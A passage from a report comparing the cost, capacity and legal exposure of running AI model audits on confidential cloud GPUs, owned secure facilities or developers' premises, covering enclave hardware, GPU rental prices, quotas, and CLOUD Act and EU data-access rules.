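These figures are for machines running day and night. If the auditor tested for only eight hours each weekday and switched the machines off the rest of the time, the four audits would take 3,840 GPU-hours and cost about $27,000 on Azure. Each restart would require a new attestation and another transfer of the weights. An auditor that owned its machines would save at most a little electricity by working the same hours.

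An auditor who works on the developer's premises avoids nearly all these costs, since the developer already has the machines and the guards. The auditor still pays for travel and staff time, and gives up the control discussed in the previous section.

### One large machine or eight small ones

The $113,000 is the price of renting eight separate machines with one GPU each, not one protected machine with eight. Microsoft lists only a one-GPU size in its confidential H100 series, with 94 gigabytes of GPU memory. Eight such machines can each run a copy of a small model and process different questions at the same time, but a model too large for one GPU needs several linked together.

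*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study, lists how much memory some open models need at one byte per parameter. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, needs 70 gigabytes and would fit on one of Microsoft's machines. GLM-4.5 needs 355 gigabytes and Kimi K2 needs about 1,000, so neither would fit. The leading commercial models are probably at least as large.

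For a large model, the auditor should compare the owned server with a rented machine whose eight GPUs are also linked. Amazon's prepaid blocks would cost about $96,000 for the four audits, but they do not offer confidential computing. Holori's *a3-highgpu-8g* (2026) listed Google's ordinary eight-GPU machine at $88.49 an hour in January. If Google's surcharge applied to that machine in the same way, it would cost about $97 an hour, or about $196,000 for the four audits. An owned server in a commercial data centre would then be about $52,000 cheaper.

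Pour Demain's trial ran on eight confidential GPUs, so protected machines of this size exist. There seems to be no public list price for one, so an auditor would have to ask for a quote.

### Resale value and changes in rental prices

The yearly costs above assume that the server is worthless after five years. If the owner could then sell it for 30% of its purchase price, the fixed cost would fall by about $1,800 per GPU a year, and the break-even for the commercial data centre in East US 2 would drop from 29% to 27%. If it sold for 50%, the break-even would drop to 25%, still above the 23% for the firm with four audits.

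Used GPUs have kept their value better than many people expected. In Barkr's index, quality-adjusted resale prices were 18% higher in March 2026 than in July 2024. But that period is less than two years of a five-year life, and the index is Barkr's own.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains how a chip's resale value could collapse. Each new generation does more work per watt, so a data centre with a fixed power supply can earn more by replacing old chips. Once an H100 earns less than its electricity and cooling cost, hardly anyone will want to buy it. At $2.74 an hour, it still earns about 13 times its electricity cost. An auditor may lose the resale value sooner if a nervous developer insists on destroying the hardware after an audit.

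Falling rental prices would make owning less attractive, and for a time they fell quickly. Barkr reports that the hourly price of an H100 dropped by 60% to 70% from its 2024 peak. It then rose again in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April that H100 rental prices had risen by 40%. By autumn, prices had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to data from the venture capital firm a16z in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Azure's list price for the confidential H100 did not rise with them, and CloudOptimo's *VM Type* already listed it at $6.98 in October 2025.

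Whether buying a server now saves an auditor money therefore depends on rental prices over the next five years, which nobody has forecast well. If the price starts at $6.98 and falls by 10% a year, it averages $5.72 over five years, and the break-even for the lightly staffed room rises from 42% to 52%. If the price rises by 10% a year, it averages $8.52 and the break-even falls to 34%. In either case, the firm with four audits should rent instead of building a secure room. But rising prices would lower the break-even for a server in a commercial data centre to 24%, and one more audit a year would then justify buying that server.

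### Long rental contracts

Cloud companies give discounts to customers who commit to a machine for a year or more. Cloud Mercato lists a one-year commitment to Azure's confidential H100 in East US 2 at $45,859, or $5.24 an hour. The customer pays this whether or not it uses the machine, so the commitment saves money only if the customer uses the machine for more than 45,859 / 6.98 = 6,570 hours in the year, or 75% utilisation. The firm with four audits would pay about $367,000 for eight committed GPUs, more than three times the cost of renting them by the hour.

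At these prices, the room with a constant guard never saves money, so an auditor would build it only for the extra security. In the table, it breaks even with hourly rental in East US 2 at 84% use. But an auditor that busy could commit to Azure's machines for $45,859 per GPU, which is less than the room's fixed cost of $50,000. The lightly staffed room would still be cheaper than the commitment, at about $26,800 for a GPU in use all year.

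Google's discounts for committed use are too small to affect the comparison. Holori puts them at 3% for a one-year commitment and 6% for three years. Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* says that customers who commit to GPUs must attach a reservation, which they cannot change or cancel during the term. An auditor would keep paying for the reserved GPU even if the next developer it audits needs a different GPU or a machine in another country.

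### What published comparisons leave out

Studies of owned and rented AI computing reach different answers partly because they count different costs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) calculates a cost of $0.78 an hour for an example GPU in constant use, counting depreciation, electricity and yearly maintenance at 3% of the purchase price. It divides this by utilisation to find the cost of a useful hour. For the firm with four audits, whose utilisation is 23%, the result would be $3.39, still less than half of what Azure charges for a confidential machine. But the formula omits staff, network equipment and a secure room. With the fuller costs used here, a useful hour on the server in a commercial data centre would cost that firm $8.93.

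*Who Pays for Thinking?* estimates a cost of $2.40 per busy hour, plus electricity, assuming 70% utilisation and the hosting price a large tenant would pay. At 50% utilisation, the cost rises to $3.40. The paper presents these rates as scenarios, not as costs observed at a real supplier.

The Carnegie Mellon study estimates how many months an organisation must run an open model on its own hardware before the total cost falls below that of a commercial AI service. Its monthly output figures imply about 176 hours of use a month, or 24% utilisation, which is close to the audit firm's level. The study finds that owning suits sustained, heavy use, but its break-even times don't apply to audits, because an auditor can't replace the model under audit with an open one and the cost of a guarded room would delay break-even.

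Companies that publish price comparisons often sell one of the options. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), published by the GPU rental company Spheron, lists a single H100 card at $25,000 to $35,000 and rental at $2.20 to $12.29 an hour. Buying a card would pay off after 85 days of constant use at the lowest purchase price and highest rental price, or after 1.8 years at the highest purchase price and lowest rental price. A seller could truthfully use either estimate, and neither includes the price of a server to hold the card.

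Other figures in this section also come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. JLL and CBRE earn money from data-centre leases, Plante Moran advises companies that want secure rooms, and a16z invests in AI companies. The NIST and Air Force contracts are better evidence of prices because they record actual purchases, though government buyers may get terms that a small auditor would not.

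### Sharing a facility

Few auditors can keep eight GPUs busy for half the year on their own, but several could share a server. Suppose each firm runs four three-week audits, as above, and the firms split all costs equally.

| Firms sharing | Utilisation | Average gap between audits | Yearly cost per firm, lightly staffed room | Yearly cost per firm, constantly guarded room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
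| 1 | 23% | 70 days | $203,000 | $403,000 |
| 2 | 46% | 25 days | $103,000 | $203,000 |
| 3 | 69% | 9 days | $70,000 | $137,000 |
| 4 | 92% | 2 days | $53,000 | $103,000 |

Each firm would pay $113,000 to rent from Azure in East US 2. The lightly staffed room becomes cheaper than Azure once two firms share it, though each saves only about $9,000. The constantly guarded room becomes cheaper only when four firms share it, but staff would then have less than two days between audits to prepare for the next developer, and any overrun would delay the next firm. Sharing it among three firms would leave enough time, but each would pay $24,000 more than on Azure.

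*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) found the same effect of sharing among software developers. It compared three ways to run an AI coding assistant over four weeks: on a shared machine in the company's own building, on a machine reserved for one developer, and through a commercial service. Across the range of wages, GPU prices and times spent checking the assistant's work that it tested, the shared machine was always cheaper than the commercial service, by 9% to 56%. The reserved machine always cost more than the service, from about 10% more to more than double. At the study's central prices, sharing stopped saving money once a single developer had to pay for more than 60% of the machine's hours.

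Audits usually have to run one at a time on a shared machine to keep each AI developer's weights separate, whereas software developers can use one simultaneously. Sharing also works less well if several AI developers want audits just before release, because the firms would then queue in some months and pay for an idle room in others.

American defence contractors already share secure rooms for classified work, known as SCIFs. Plante Moran describes a growing market in SCIFs that companies can lease or use by subscription, which suits small firms that can't spend millions on a room before they have won a contract. *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a US government programme, launched in September, to place about 50 mobile SCIFs across the country. These rooms are for classified government work,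 and many may lack the power and cooling for a ten-kilowatt server, but a group of auditors could lease or subscribe to a room built for one in the same way.

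## How quickly can each option take on larger models and more audits?

An auditor may outgrow its machines because a developer's next model is larger, or because several developers want audits in the same month. A larger model needs more GPUs inside a single enclave. Extra audits can run on separate machines, but each audit needs its own contract, code review and staff.

### How many GPUs one model needs

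A model runs at full speed only if all its weights fit in GPU memory. If it has N billion parameters stored at b bytes each, and each GPU has m gigabytes of memory, the weights need at least

g = N × b / m

GPUs, rounded up.

Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 1,050 gigabytes. A standard H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 14 of them. H100 servers usually hold eight GPUs, so the auditor needs two servers.

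| Storage per parameter | Size of the weights | 80-gigabyte GPUs | Eight-GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 2,100 GB | 27 | 4 |
| 1 byte | 1,050 GB | 14 | 2 |
| Half a byte | 525 GB | 7 | 1 |

The half-byte version fits on one server, but such compression may weaken the model.

The model also needs memory to store numbers for every token it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The example model from earlier has 80 layers that each produce 8,000 two-byte numbers per token. If it stores two such sets per layer, each token takes up 2.56 megabytes and a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up 25.6 gigabytes. Two H100 servers have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Loading the one-byte weights leaves 230 gigabytes, enough for eight such conversations at once. Many recent models store far less per token, so they could handle more.

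Newer GPUs have more memory, so fewer are needed to hold a model. One eight-GPU server can hold the one-byte version if each GPU has more than 131 gigabytes, and NVIDIA's B200 has about 180. NVIDIA's latest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, links 72 GPUs in one rack. ITC.ua's *Google больше не заставляет выбирать между TPU и NVIDIA* gives the rack's total GPU memory as 20.7 terabytes, enough for 19 copies of the one-byte version.

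### Enclaves that cover several GPUs

If a model is spread over several GPUs, the protection has to cover all of them and the links between them. NVIDIA's *supported platforms* lists one mode that protects a single H100 or H200 and another, Protected PCIe, that protects several together. Protected PCIe is generally available for servers with eight H100s. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, protection on the newer B200 and B300 can cover up to eight GPUs and encrypt the links between them.

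The auditor has to take the whole server in these multi-GPU modes. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* requires assigning all the GPUs, and the switches that connect them, to one virtual machine. An auditor whose model needs three of a server's eight GPUs therefore pays for all eight.

A larger model does not necessarily lose more speed to encryption. When NVIDIA tested a model with 397 billion parameters on a B300 server, output fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the length of the prompts and the number of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, which matches only the better results, and it used modified versions of two software packages to get them. *General Availability* (Hande, 2024), Microsoft's launch announcement for its confidential H100 machines, reported that small models lost the most speed. Pour Demain's trial showed that white-box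 work is slower.

NVIDIA says that Vera Rubin extends protection across the full rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* quotes the company calling it the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment". Such a rack could hold a model of several trillion parameters in one enclave, though no published audit has used one.

What NVIDIA's hardware supports is well ahead of what the two largest confidential GPU clouds in this comparison put on their public lists.

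| NVIDIA hardware | GPUs that one enclave can cover | Confidential machines listed by Azure or Google in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | One, or all eight in a server | One GPU per machine, from both |
| H200 | One, or all in a server | None |
| RTX PRO 6000 | One | One GPU per machine, from Google |
| B200 and B300 | Up to eight | None |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, according to NVIDIA | None |

Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* rules out clusters of confidential GPU machines, so an auditor can't get around this limit by renting 14 machines and connecting them. For a larger model, the auditor has to find a specialist supplier or make a private arrangement.

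Large customers can get cloud configurations that are not publicly listed. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes how Google hosts part of Apple's private AI service on Blackwell GPUs with Intel TDX, a combination Google does not list for ordinary customers. A leading AI developer might be able to negotiate something similar for its audits, though a small auditor probably couldn't.

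### What the clouds have only announced

Several cloud providers began renting out Nvidia's Vera Rubin in late 2026. Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, reported its arrival at CoreWeave on 1 October, and Google scheduled its machines for November. On 1 December, Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, announced two kinds of Amazon machine, a smaller one for models of up to about one trillion parameters and a larger one for models of several trillion.

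A cloud may not have switched on the enclave features of every GPU it rents out. dpa-AFX's *Google Cloud, NVIDIA To Make Vera Rubin-Powered A5X Instances Generally Available* (2026) reported in October that Google planned to offer rack-scale confidential computing but did not offer it yet. Google will offer it on bare-metal machines, which customers rent without the cloud's usual virtual-machine software.

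Google has also announced confidential computing for TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself. AMD, which makes the main processor in the new TPU 8tx system, calls that system the first cloud TPU system with this protection. The protection could help developers who have written their model's code for TPUs and don't want to adapt it to NVIDIA's GPUs. But TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that Google has not published key security details, and that Google's documentation still says customers cannot attach TPUs to confidential machines.

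### Audits that fit on one GPU

One protected GPU is enough for many audits. Azure's machine has 94 gigabytes of GPU memory, so it can hold a model of up to about 90 billion parameters at one byte each, or 45 billion at two bytes each, though a model that large would leave little working memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single 80-gigabyte H100.

Hande recommends Azure's machine for small and medium-sized models, including Llama 2, the image generator Stable Diffusion and the speech recogniser Whisper. OpenAI tested it with Whisper before the launch. Most medical-imaging and credit models should also fit, as should many of the separate filters developers use to block dangerous prompts.

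For these models, an auditor can rent more one-GPU machines and divide the questions among them. Each machine needs its own attestation check, but software can run these checks automatically once the auditor and developer have agreed on the expected hashes.

### Regions, quotas and reservations

Microsoft launched its confidential H100 machine in two regions in September 2024. Two years later, it was available in only four. Google's confidential H100 is available in three regions, and its confidential RTX PRO 6000 in 19.

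| Machine | Regions | Ways to rent |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, one H100 | West Europe (Netherlands), Central US, East US 2, South Central US | By the hour, or with a yearly commitment |
| Google, one H100 | Netherlands, Iowa, Ohio | Spot, or "flex-start" for up to seven days |
| Google, one RTX PRO 6000 | **Europe:** Finland, Belgium, London, Netherlands, Milan, Berlin. **Asia:** Taiwan, Mumbai, Delhi, Singapore, Jakarta. **US:** Iowa, South Carolina, Virginia, Ohio, Dallas, Oregon, Salt Lake City, Las Vegas | On demand, spot, flex-start or reserved |

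Azure's and Google Cloud's European H100s are in the Netherlands, according to Cloud Mercato for Azure and Google Cloud for its own regions. An auditor that must keep its data in another European country would have to use the RTX PRO 6000.

That GPU has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than either cloud's H100. But Google pairs it with AMD's SEV, which is older than the SEV-SNP described earlier and lacks its checks against memory tampering. A developer with valuable weights may insist on those checks.

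An auditor also needs a quota, which is the cloud company's permission to use a certain number of processors or GPUs. On Azure, the auditor may have to file a support request with Microsoft to increase it. Microsoft warns that quotas are "not capacity guarantees", so an auditor with permission to start eight machines may find only three available.

Google's H100 rules are stricter. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, customers can rent the confidential H100 only as a spot machine or through flex-start. With flex-start, the auditor requests machines for a set period of up to seven days. A three-week audit would therefore take at least three runs, each with a new attestation and another transfer of the weights. The $12.02 an hour used for Google in the cost comparison is a rough guide, because it is based on an on-demand price that the auditor could not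 choose.

Google Cloud's *troubleshoot quota errors* says that the confidential H100 uses a separate quota for machines that Google can interrupt. An auditor with an ordinary H100 quota may still have to apply for this one.

Newly launched machines can require approval beyond quota. In an undated forum post, *Confidential VM with H100 GPU blocked*, a Google customer with the right quota reported being unable to start a confidential H100 because Google had not enabled the feature for their project. This is one person's experience from the trial period, but auditors who want the newest enclaves may face similar restrictions.

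### Buying and installing a server

An auditor that buys a server can choose hardware that Azure and Google do not offer with confidential computing. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* promotes enclaves on customers' premises as a way for model owners to protect their weights on machines they do not own. If a model needs eight linked GPUs, an auditor may therefore find it easier to buy a server with an enclave than to rent one, although a purchased server takes longer to set up.

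| Step | Confidential cloud | Dedicated secure facility |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Open a paid account and request a quota | Choose a supplier and approve the purchase |
| Hardware | Wait for free machines in a supported region | Wait for manufacture and delivery |
| Power and space | Already in place | Find electricity, cooling and a secure room |
| Set-up | Start the machine and check its attestation | Install and test the server, then check its attestation |
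| Security approval | The developer accepts the cloud, region and enclave | The developer also inspects the room and checks the staff |
| Another audit at the same time | More quota and more free machines | Often another server, and perhaps another room |

No supplier seems to publish a delivery time for a single eight-GPU server, so an auditor should get a date written into the contract. The launch of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform gives some idea of the wait for the newest hardware. NVIDIA described the platform in detail on 5 January 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026) and announced on 31 May that it was increasing production (NVIDIA, 2026). Amazon customers could rent it on 1 December, almost 11 months after the January description.

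An auditor that wants 16 GPUs also competes with far larger buyers, and suppliers have little reason to delay a large order to serve a small one. Google aims to install up to 960,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, according to dpa-AFX, and Buck reports that Amazon plans to add two million NVIDIA GPUs in 2027 and 2028.

Memory chips, which both GPUs and their servers need, are also in short supply, and the chief of SK Hynix, a leading manufacturer, expects the shortage to last through 2030. The shortage limits how fast cloud companies can add machines too, but their customers can use machines already installed, while anyone buying their own has to wait for new ones.

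Getting enough electricity may take longer than getting the server. NVIDIA says Vera Rubin produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the system before it. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, takes this sales pitch as a sign that power is now scarcer than chips. A full Vera Rubin rack also needs liquid cooling, which an ordinary office or secure meeting room does not have.

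Some of these steps can happen at the same time. If D is the delivery time, R the time to prepare the room and its power, I the installation time and A the time for security approval, the first audit can start after

T = max(D, R) + I + A.

Suppose, for illustration, that delivery takes 12 weeks, the room 26, installation 2 and approval 4. The auditor can start after 32 weeks. If the memory shortage doubles the delivery time to 24 weeks, the start date does not change, because the room still takes longer. But if the auditor later adds a second server to the same approved room, the longer delivery time means that server is ready in week 26 instead of week 14. The shortage would therefore affect an expanding auditor more than one building its first room.

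One owned server may be able to handle several small audits at once. Lenovo, which makes such servers, describes a mode that can assign each GPU to its own confidential virtual machine. But NVIDIA's rules for confidential containers, a different way of packaging the software, require all the GPUs to be assigned to one virtual machine. The auditor should therefore choose its software before it counts on running eight separate audits, one per GPU. Developers would also have to accept having their weights on the same server as a rival's.

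An auditor that works at the developer's site doesn't have to wait for hardware. If the auditor wants to hide its questions there, the developer has to switch its servers to a confidential mode and give the auditor a way to check them.

### When everyone wants the same GPUs

Cloud companies can offer machines at short notice because their customers usually need them at different times. Suppose 100 customers each need one machine for 23% of the year, as the audit firm in the cost comparison does. If their needs are unrelated, an average of 23 machines are in use, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.23 × 0.77), or about 4.2. A cloud with 32 machines could then serve everyone on about 98% of days. But if all 100 customers want a machine in the same week, 68 have to wait.

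Audits are likely to cluster because developers often release competing models within weeks of each other, and an auditor can't start until the model is nearly finished. The developer and its customers may also want extra GPUs around the release. There are no public figures on how often confidential GPUs run out, but the steep rise in rental prices during 2026 suggests that spare GPUs of every kind were scarce.

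An auditor always has access to a server it owns but cannot expand it for a busy month. If three developers each ask for a three-week audit on the same day, one server would finish them after three, six and nine weeks. The EU Code's guideline of 20 business days is about four weeks, so two of the three would finish late. A cloud could run all three at once if it had enough free machines.

An auditor can prepare for cloud shortages by getting its quota approved months ahead and by reserving machines where the cloud allows it. Young and Lugani's *From clicks to clusters* advises Google's customers to plan capacity early with their account team. Google accepts reservations for the confidential RTX PRO 6000 but not for the confidential H100. The auditor pays for reserved machines even if the developer finishes the model two weeks late.

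Keeping a second cloud ready takes more work than opening a second account. Azure's confidential H100 machines use AMD processors and Google's use Intel ones, so their attestations differ. The auditor and the developer would have to review both systems and agree on the expected hashes for each before the audit. SecureBio had only four days to test Astra, so it would have had no time to do this after finding the first cloud full.

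### The work that extra machines do not speed up

More GPUs shorten only the part of an audit that runs on GPUs. If people need H days for contracts, code review and other preparation, and the tests need C days on one GPU, then n GPUs that share the tests evenly finish the audit in

H + C / n days.

If the human work takes ten days and the tests take six days on one GPU, the audit takes 16 days. Using eight GPUs reduces that to 10.75 days, and adding more can't bring it below ten. If the parties instead cut the human work to five days, the audit would take 11 days with one GPU.

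The human work also grows with the number of audits. Three audits at once may need three contracts, three code reviews and three teams that can judge the answers. An auditor can rent eight GPUs for an afternoon, but it can't hire extra biologists that way, because they wouldn't already know its secret questions.

Auditors and developers can reuse some of this work. If both have approved a standard test program, they need to review only what is new in the next audit. Trask and colleagues note that ordinary question-and-answer tests don't need the trial run with mock files if the developer uses a standard interface. They hope eventually to have standard checks that need almost no human effort.

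A secure facility must also vet its staff, which takes time regardless of the number of servers. Staffing a room around the clock under the two-person rule takes 336 person-hours a week, or 8.4 full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and sickness. A second audit in a separate room would double this. An auditor that expects to grow should therefore start vetting staff when it orders the server, because it can't use the server until enough people are cleared to enter the room.

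## Who can reach the audit data, physically and by law?

Suppose a Belgian auditor tests an American developer's model on a rented machine in a Microsoft-run data centre in the Netherlands. The data's residency is Dutch, because the machine stores and processes it there. Its sovereignty is mixed, because Dutch and EU law apply in the building but American courts can give orders to Microsoft and the developer. Custody of the keys is a separate matter. If the developer keeps the key to the weights and the auditor keeps the key to the test questions, Microsoft can't read the files it stores.

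The auditor can change each of these without changing the others. Moving the work from Virginia to the Netherlands changes the data's residency but leaves Microsoft under American law. Taking the encryption keys out of Microsoft's key store changes what Microsoft could hand over in either country.

### Who can get what

| Who wants the data | Confidential cloud | Auditor's own facility | Developer's premises |
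|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | Encrypted files, account records and anything stored unencrypted | Nothing | Nothing, unless the developer rents its machines |
| Auditor's staff | Their questions, and the results the agreed program releases | Everything, including the weights if the server has no enclave | What the developer lets them see |
| Developer | Its weights, and the results the agreed program releases | The draft report, and whatever the contract adds | Everything on its machines, including the questions if there is no enclave |
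| Court | Whatever the cloud company, auditor or developer can produce | Whatever the auditor or developer can produce | Whatever the developer can produce, and the auditor's own notes |
| AI regulator | Information it can require from the developer, including its copy of the findings | The same | The same |
| Foreign government | Data it can demand through the cloud company or its parent | Data it can demand through the auditor's foreign offices | Data it can demand through the developer, if it is the developer's home government |

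If a neutral body hosts the machines, its staff and its home country's courts take the place of the auditor's.

American authorities can already order an American developer to produce its own weights, so a second copy in the Netherlands adds little legal exposure. But perhaps nobody in the United States held the auditor's questions, transcripts and draft findings before the audit, so using an American cloud company could bring them within reach of American courts. A European developer's weights could be exposed in the same way.

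### What American authorities can demand from a cloud company

The CLOUD Act of 2018 (18 U.S.C. § 2713) covers companies that provide communication or remote computing services, including cloud companies. When American authorities make a valid demand, these companies must disclose customer data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020) explain in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* that control has replaced location as the deciding factor.

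American courts disagree on whether control of data means having a legal right to it or being able to get it in practice. The difference matters if a European subsidiary holds the files and its American parent is ordered to hand them over.

The authorities still have to follow the procedures in section 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. The information they get depends on what the cloud company can read.

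| Material | What the authority needs | What the company can produce if its customers hold the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and questions on disk | A warrant or, in some cases, a subpoena or court order with notice to the customer | Encrypted copies |
| Transcripts and findings in ordinary storage outside the enclave | The same | Readable copies |
| Machine logs and file sizes | A warrant, or a court order based on specific facts | Readable records |
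| Customer's name and address, session times, network addresses, services used and means of payment | A subpoena | Readable records |

The readable records alone might show that a biology auditor rented GPUs for three weeks before a developer announced a new model. The size of an encrypted file also hints at the size of the model inside it. For example, a file of 1,050 gigabytes would suggest about a trillion parameters at one byte each. The auditor can hide the model's size by adding meaningless data to the file, but the records would still show who paid the bill.

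With a warrant, the authority can get the contents of files without telling the customer, and it never has to tell the customer about getting account records. It can also require the company to preserve evidence for 90 days while it seeks an order, and can extend this by another 90. Microsoft might therefore keep an encrypted copy of the weights for six months after the auditor thought it had deleted them. The copy is useless without the key, so destroying the key at the end of an audit matters more than deleting the file.

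A cloud company can ask a court to cancel or narrow a demand for contents because it conflicts with foreign law. The CLOUD Act created a special motion for this, which is available only if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and the foreign government has an agreement in force with the United States and offers cloud companies similar rights. The company normally has 14 days to file the motion. Without such an agreement, it can still raise the conflict under older case law, where judges weigh the interests of both countries.

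Given these conditions, it makes sense for the Belgian auditor to rent the Dutch machine, even if the American developer pays for it. The auditor would then be the customer entitled to any notice, and the special motion could become available once the necessary agreement exists. The motion is unavailable if the developer rents the machine, because the customer is then American.

### What European law restricts

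The EU has separate rules for personal and non-personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, such as patient records or a transcript in which a model discusses a real person. Article 44 allows transfers to countries outside the EU only if they meet the conditions in Chapter V. Under Article 48, a foreign order to disclose personal data can be enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, which lets states request evidence from each other. The other grounds for transfer in Chapter V still apply.

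A foreign authority's request does not by itself make a disclosure lawful, according to *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. A company in the EU must find a legal basis for the disclosure in Article 6, and then a ground for the transfer in Chapter V. If a treaty provides for cooperation between public authorities, the company should generally refer the foreign authority to its national counterpart.

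In the Dutch example, an American authority may serve its order on Microsoft's parent company in the United States, which then asks its European subsidiary for the data. The EDPB says Article 48 doesn't apply to that order, because the authority and the parent company are in the same country. The subsidiary still needs a legal basis and a ground for the transfer, but it can't refuse merely by pointing out that no treaty supports the order.

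Most weights, test questions and scores are non-personal data, and Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, published on EUR-Lex, applies to them when a cloud company holds them in the EU. Cloud companies must take technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. A foreign order for such data is enforceable only under an international agreement. If there is no agreement and obeying the order would risk such a conflict, the company may comply only if

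1. the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific, reasoned and proportionate;
2. a foreign court can review the company's objection;
3. that court has the power to consider the interests that European law protects.

The company can ask a national authority whether the order meets these conditions, in particular if the order concerns trade secrets, as an order for model weights would. If the authority doesn't reply within a month, the company may refuse the order on those grounds. If it complies, it must disclose only the minimum and tell the customer first, although it can delay this notice for as long as a law enforcement investigation requires. These rules have applied since 12 September 2025, according to the European Commission.

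The national authority in Europe has a month to give its view, but a cloud company has only 14 days to file the special American motion, so it may have to file before it knows what the authority thinks. The American deadline can be extended by agreement or with the court's permission. Neither European law stops an American judge from penalising Microsoft for disobeying an order, but both give Microsoft a reason to object, and it risks breaking European law if it complies too quickly.

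The Data Act's rules on government access do not affect transfers to private people or companies, according to *International governmental access to data* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Belgian auditor can therefore send its findings to the American developer without going through Article 32. The Commission has since proposed changes to the Act (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission*, 2025), so auditors should check the current text before relying on it in a contract.

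Under the EU's "e-evidence" regulation, an authority in one member state can order a cloud company directly to preserve or produce electronic evidence, wherever the data is. Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, described this power to a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). An auditor that moves its data to a European cloud gains protection from foreign governments, but European authorities can still demand the data.

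### Do customer-held keys settle the matter?

Cloud companies argue that encryption makes foreign orders largely irrelevant. Arnaud David of Amazon Web Services (AWS) told the French inquiry that a company can hand over only what it can technically access, and that AWS uses technology that keeps it out of its customers' data. He said no request had led AWS to give the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States, and confirmed when asked that this included requests that came with a secrecy order. De Bilbao said Microsoft does not give authorities its customers' encryption keys or any way around the protection.

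The technical side of this argument is sound for an ordinary warrant. If the machine has up-to-date patches and a verified attestation, as Bartock and colleagues require, a warrant served on Microsoft would yield encrypted files and the readable records listed above.

Customer-held keys don't always protect data from an authority, because it can order whoever holds the key to produce it. In the Dutch example, the American developer holds the key to the weights, so customer-held keys don't protect the weights from American courts. They do protect the auditor's questions, because that key is in Belgium and an American authority would need Belgian help or some power over the auditor. Splitting the keys between the developer and the auditor therefore has a legal benefit as well as the technical one described earlier.

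The meaning of "control" is also open to dispute. A company that can't read a file today might be able to read the next one by changing its systems, for instance by releasing a modified version of the software under the enclave or by no longer updating a machine with a known flaw. American criminal warrants cover data that already exists, and it is uncertain how far a court could make a company weaken its own product. Intelligence law is more worrying because it operates in secret. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers surveillance of foreigners outside the United States, lets the government require technical help as well as information.

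Outsiders can't measure how often this happens. At the French hearing, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud said that American law prevents the company from discussing such requests and that its transparency report gives only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. The companies testified under oath, and their statements deserve some weight, but a company's French staff may not know about a secret order sent to its American headquarters.

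A government that has the cloud company's cooperation could also use the physical attacks on enclaves described earlier. If the cloud company runs the service that checks attestations, as Google did in the Gemini trial, a government could also pressure the company over how it runs that service. Customer-held keys are enough if the main concern is a routine criminal investigation that happens to involve the auditor's account, but they are less reassuring if a government wants the test questions badly enough to target the audit itself.

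Even perfect encryption can't stop a cloud company from cutting off a customer, and a government could use sanctions to force it to do so. An auditor that lost its account halfway through an audit might lose its work too.

### What Microsoft told the French Senate

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without France's consent. "No, I can't guarantee that," he replied, in a translation quoted in Pixel Envy's *French Data Under U.S. Firms Is Not Protected From U.S. Government Access*. The question concerned data that Microsoft receives from UGAP, which buys for French schools, town halls and local administrations, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and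 Cloud Act* reports that Microsoft's representatives also said the company hands over data if a court compels it.

Eleven months later, de Bilbao told the Assemblée nationale that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority, and that it challenges every request in court. This doesn't contradict Carniaux's statement, because he was asked what American law could force Microsoft to do, while de Bilbao described what had happened so far. For an audit, the legal possibility matters more than Microsoft's record, because a government may be far more interested in questions about biological weapons or an unreleased model than in a town hall's email.

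Neither statement directly addresses confidential computing. Carniaux's answer concerned data that Microsoft could presumably read, and an order for files in an enclave would produce less. But critics who cite his testimony are right that storing data in Europe does not by itself keep it from American authorities.

### What European sovereign clouds offer

Several companies now sell "sovereign" clouds in Europe, and American companies are involved in three of the best known. Their executives described them at the 2026 hearing.

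| Service | Who runs it | The American company's role | Separation from the ordinary cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
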